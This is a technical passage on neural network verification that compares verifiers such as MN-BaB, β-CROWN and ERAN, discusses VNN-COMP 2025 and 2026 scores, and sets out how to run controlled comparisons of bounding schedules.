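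If a verifier predicts that a search using bounds that are quick to compute will time out, it can also switch to a tighter method instead of stopping, while there is still time to use it. The prediction would then have to cover both methods, since the search may time out with tight bounds too.

### Four verifiers on eight networks

Ferrari and colleagues compared their verifier, MN-BaB, with three others in 2022. ERAN combines PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints with a partial MILP encoding. OVAL and β-CROWN use branch and bound on a GPU. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images verified and the mean time. The last column gives the highest percentage that any verifier could reach, calculated as in the ablation. Both MN-BaB columns use cost-adjusted branching.

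| Network | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR | MN-BaB, ACS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2; 38 s | 69.8; 26 s | 71.6; 46 s | 71.0; 21 s | 70.3; 26 s | 73.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 78.6; 6 s | – | 77.7; 78 s | 78.3; 21 s | 77.2; 46 s | 78.6 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.5; 142 s | – | – | 19.2; 86 s | 17.6; 91 s | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 47.2; 54 s | 46.2; 18 s | 46.3; 18 s | 46.1; 16 s | 45.8; 18 s | 48.1 |
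| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 48.2; 128 s | 50.6; 42 s | 50.3; 55 s | 49.4; 50 s | 51.5; 37 s | 55.0 |
| ResNet6-A | 45; 115 s | – | 52; 263 s | 48; 203 s | 55; 171 s | 75 |
| ResNet6-B | 66; 49 s | – | 67; 106 s | 65; 51 s | 67; 38 s | 71 |
| ResNet8-A | 11; 363 s | – | 18; 497 s | 19; 391 s | 23; 371 s | 70 |

ERAN reached the limit on two MNIST networks, settling every image, but verified almost nothing on ConvSuper. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this pattern to the MILP, which works well on the smaller networks but doesn't scale to the others. MN-BaB had the highest accuracy on the networks where the MILP failed, though it tied with β-CROWN on ResNet6-B.

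The comparison also depends on the branching rule. On ResNet6-A, MN-BaB with BaBSR branching verified fewer images than β-CROWN, even though its bounds are tighter. It verified more only with ACS branching, and then by three images out of 100. The results for the other ResNets also cover 100 images each, compared with 1,000 for the remaining networks.

Choosing the best verifier for each network would have added a modest 0.9 points, averaged over all eight networks, compared with always using MN-BaB with ACS, and 5.6 points compared with always using ERAN. MN-BaB with ACS was 2.9 points behind the best result on MNIST ConvSmall, 1.6 on ConvSuper and 1.4 each on MNIST ConvBig and CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. Choosing a verifier for each image could add more, because two verifiers with similar totals may succeed on different images.

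These results are now mainly of historical interest, and some of the comparisons are uneven. Several β-CROWN figures come from an earlier paper. The dashes mark cases where a verifier did not support residual networks or failed for technical reasons, such as running out of memory, so they are not evidence about the quality of the bounds.

### The 2026 and 2025 competitions

In VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned ten points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing. For each benchmark, the organizers divided a verifier's points by the highest total and multiplied by 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. In the table, "wrong" includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

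| Verifier | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
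| Bright | – | 7 | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MILP solver and branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best verifiers again used linear bound propagation within branch and bound on a GPU.

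Simpler and solver-based methods were competitive on some benchmarks. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 MalBeWare instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. nnenum, which relies on LPs and used no GPU, proved all 139 true properties in ACAS Xu and solved every instance of Collins RUL CNN (aircraft maintenance networks) and LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing controllers). Six other verifiers also solved all of Collins RUL CNN, and eight others solved all of LinearizeNN, so these results show that LPs are sufficient on these benchmarks but don't show that they are better than other methods.

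The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked verifiers. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is right, the fall was due entirely to new benchmarks and stronger competitors. PyRAT kept its place, but it ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

### Why the scores do not measure the schedule

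α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of those points came from a benchmark on traffic sign recognition. No verifier proved a single property there. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, so more than half of the winning margin had nothing to do with proofs. On 13 of the other benchmarks, both had the full 100 points, and the scores cannot show which had the better schedule.

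Wrong answers also had a large effect on scores. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 instances, but one wrong answer reduced its score to 83. Vibecheck solved 53 and scored 100. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances but scored zero because it gave 86 wrong answers. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

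The competition can penalise a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates output ranges from samples, earned full marks on two benchmarks even though its author says its claimed proofs are unsound. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in a vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The extra proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

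The number of benchmarks a verifier enters also affects its ranking. Bright averaged 91 points over 11 benchmarks but finished two places below NNV, which averaged 60 over 19.

The organizers dropped the bonus for fast answers in 2025, so speed no longer affected the score for an instance solved within the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026, nnenum took 0.99 s and NNV took 98.3 s, and both earned ten points. A better schedule that cut a run from 90 s to 10 s would not change that instance's score, although it might allow a few more instances to finish in time.

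The verifiers also differ in their attacks, relaxations, branching rules and numerical precision. Each team chose its own settings and one of several machines of equal cost. The organizers list less tuning as an idea for future competitions. Less tuning would make the results easier to interpret, but the other differences between the verifiers would remain.

### What a controlled comparison needs

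To measure the effect of a schedule, an experiment should change only the rule that chooses the bounding method or the number of iterations. The attack, the branching rule, the order of subproblems, the computation of neuron ranges, the hardware and the time limit should stay the same. The test of stratified bounding inside BaBSR and the last step of the BaDNB ablation, which added adaptive iterations, both came close to this.

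Batch size is harder to control. Tight methods need more memory, so a batch small enough for them may leave the GPU partly idle when it runs the faster method. Giving each method its largest practical batch is fairer, if researchers report the sizes. They should also tune every version with the same effort, on instances outside the final test.

The new rule should be compared with more than one baseline. Suppose verification with loose bounds takes 10 s on one property and 600 s on another, while verification with tight bounds takes 60 s and 100 s. Always using loose bounds takes 610 s, and always using tight bounds takes 160 s. Choosing the faster method for each property with hindsight would take 110 s. A rule that takes 150 s saves 460 s over always using loose bounds, but only 10 s over always using tight ones. Only a rule that switches methods within the search tree could take less than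 110 s.

Mean times can mislead even when they exclude timeouts. Suppose version A solves 90 properties in 5 s each, and version B solves the same 90 in 4 s each and five harder ones in 400 s each. B is faster on every shared property and solves more, yet its mean time per solved property is 24.8 s, compared with 5 s for A. An experiment should report the number of timeouts, the times on properties that both versions solved, and the properties that only one solved. Subproblem counts should cover only finished searches. Results for true and false properties should be separate, because a lucky attack can find a counterexample to a false property and end a search that tight bounds could not have shortened.

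Grouping results by difficulty shows where a schedule helps. Kaulen's benchmark of certifiably trained networks, part of the 2026 competition, is a useful example. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six networks and grouped the properties by running time: up to 10 s, 10 to 100 s, 100 to 1,000 s, and timeouts. For each network, he then selected two properties from each of the two fastest groups and three from each of the other two.

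This sample contains enough hard properties to study but does not represent the whole test set. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original properties, so an average over the benchmark would have to be reweighted to estimate the time for a typical property. The groups were also defined using α,β-CROWN, which then competed on the benchmark. Researchers comparing schedules should define their groups with a separate verifier, or with the cheap method alone, before testing the new rule.

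ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, varies difficulty more directly. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The true minimum stays the same, so any extra running time comes from the new network structure and its looser relaxation. Running a switching rule on both versions would show whether the rule responds when the fast bounds get worse but the property stays the same.
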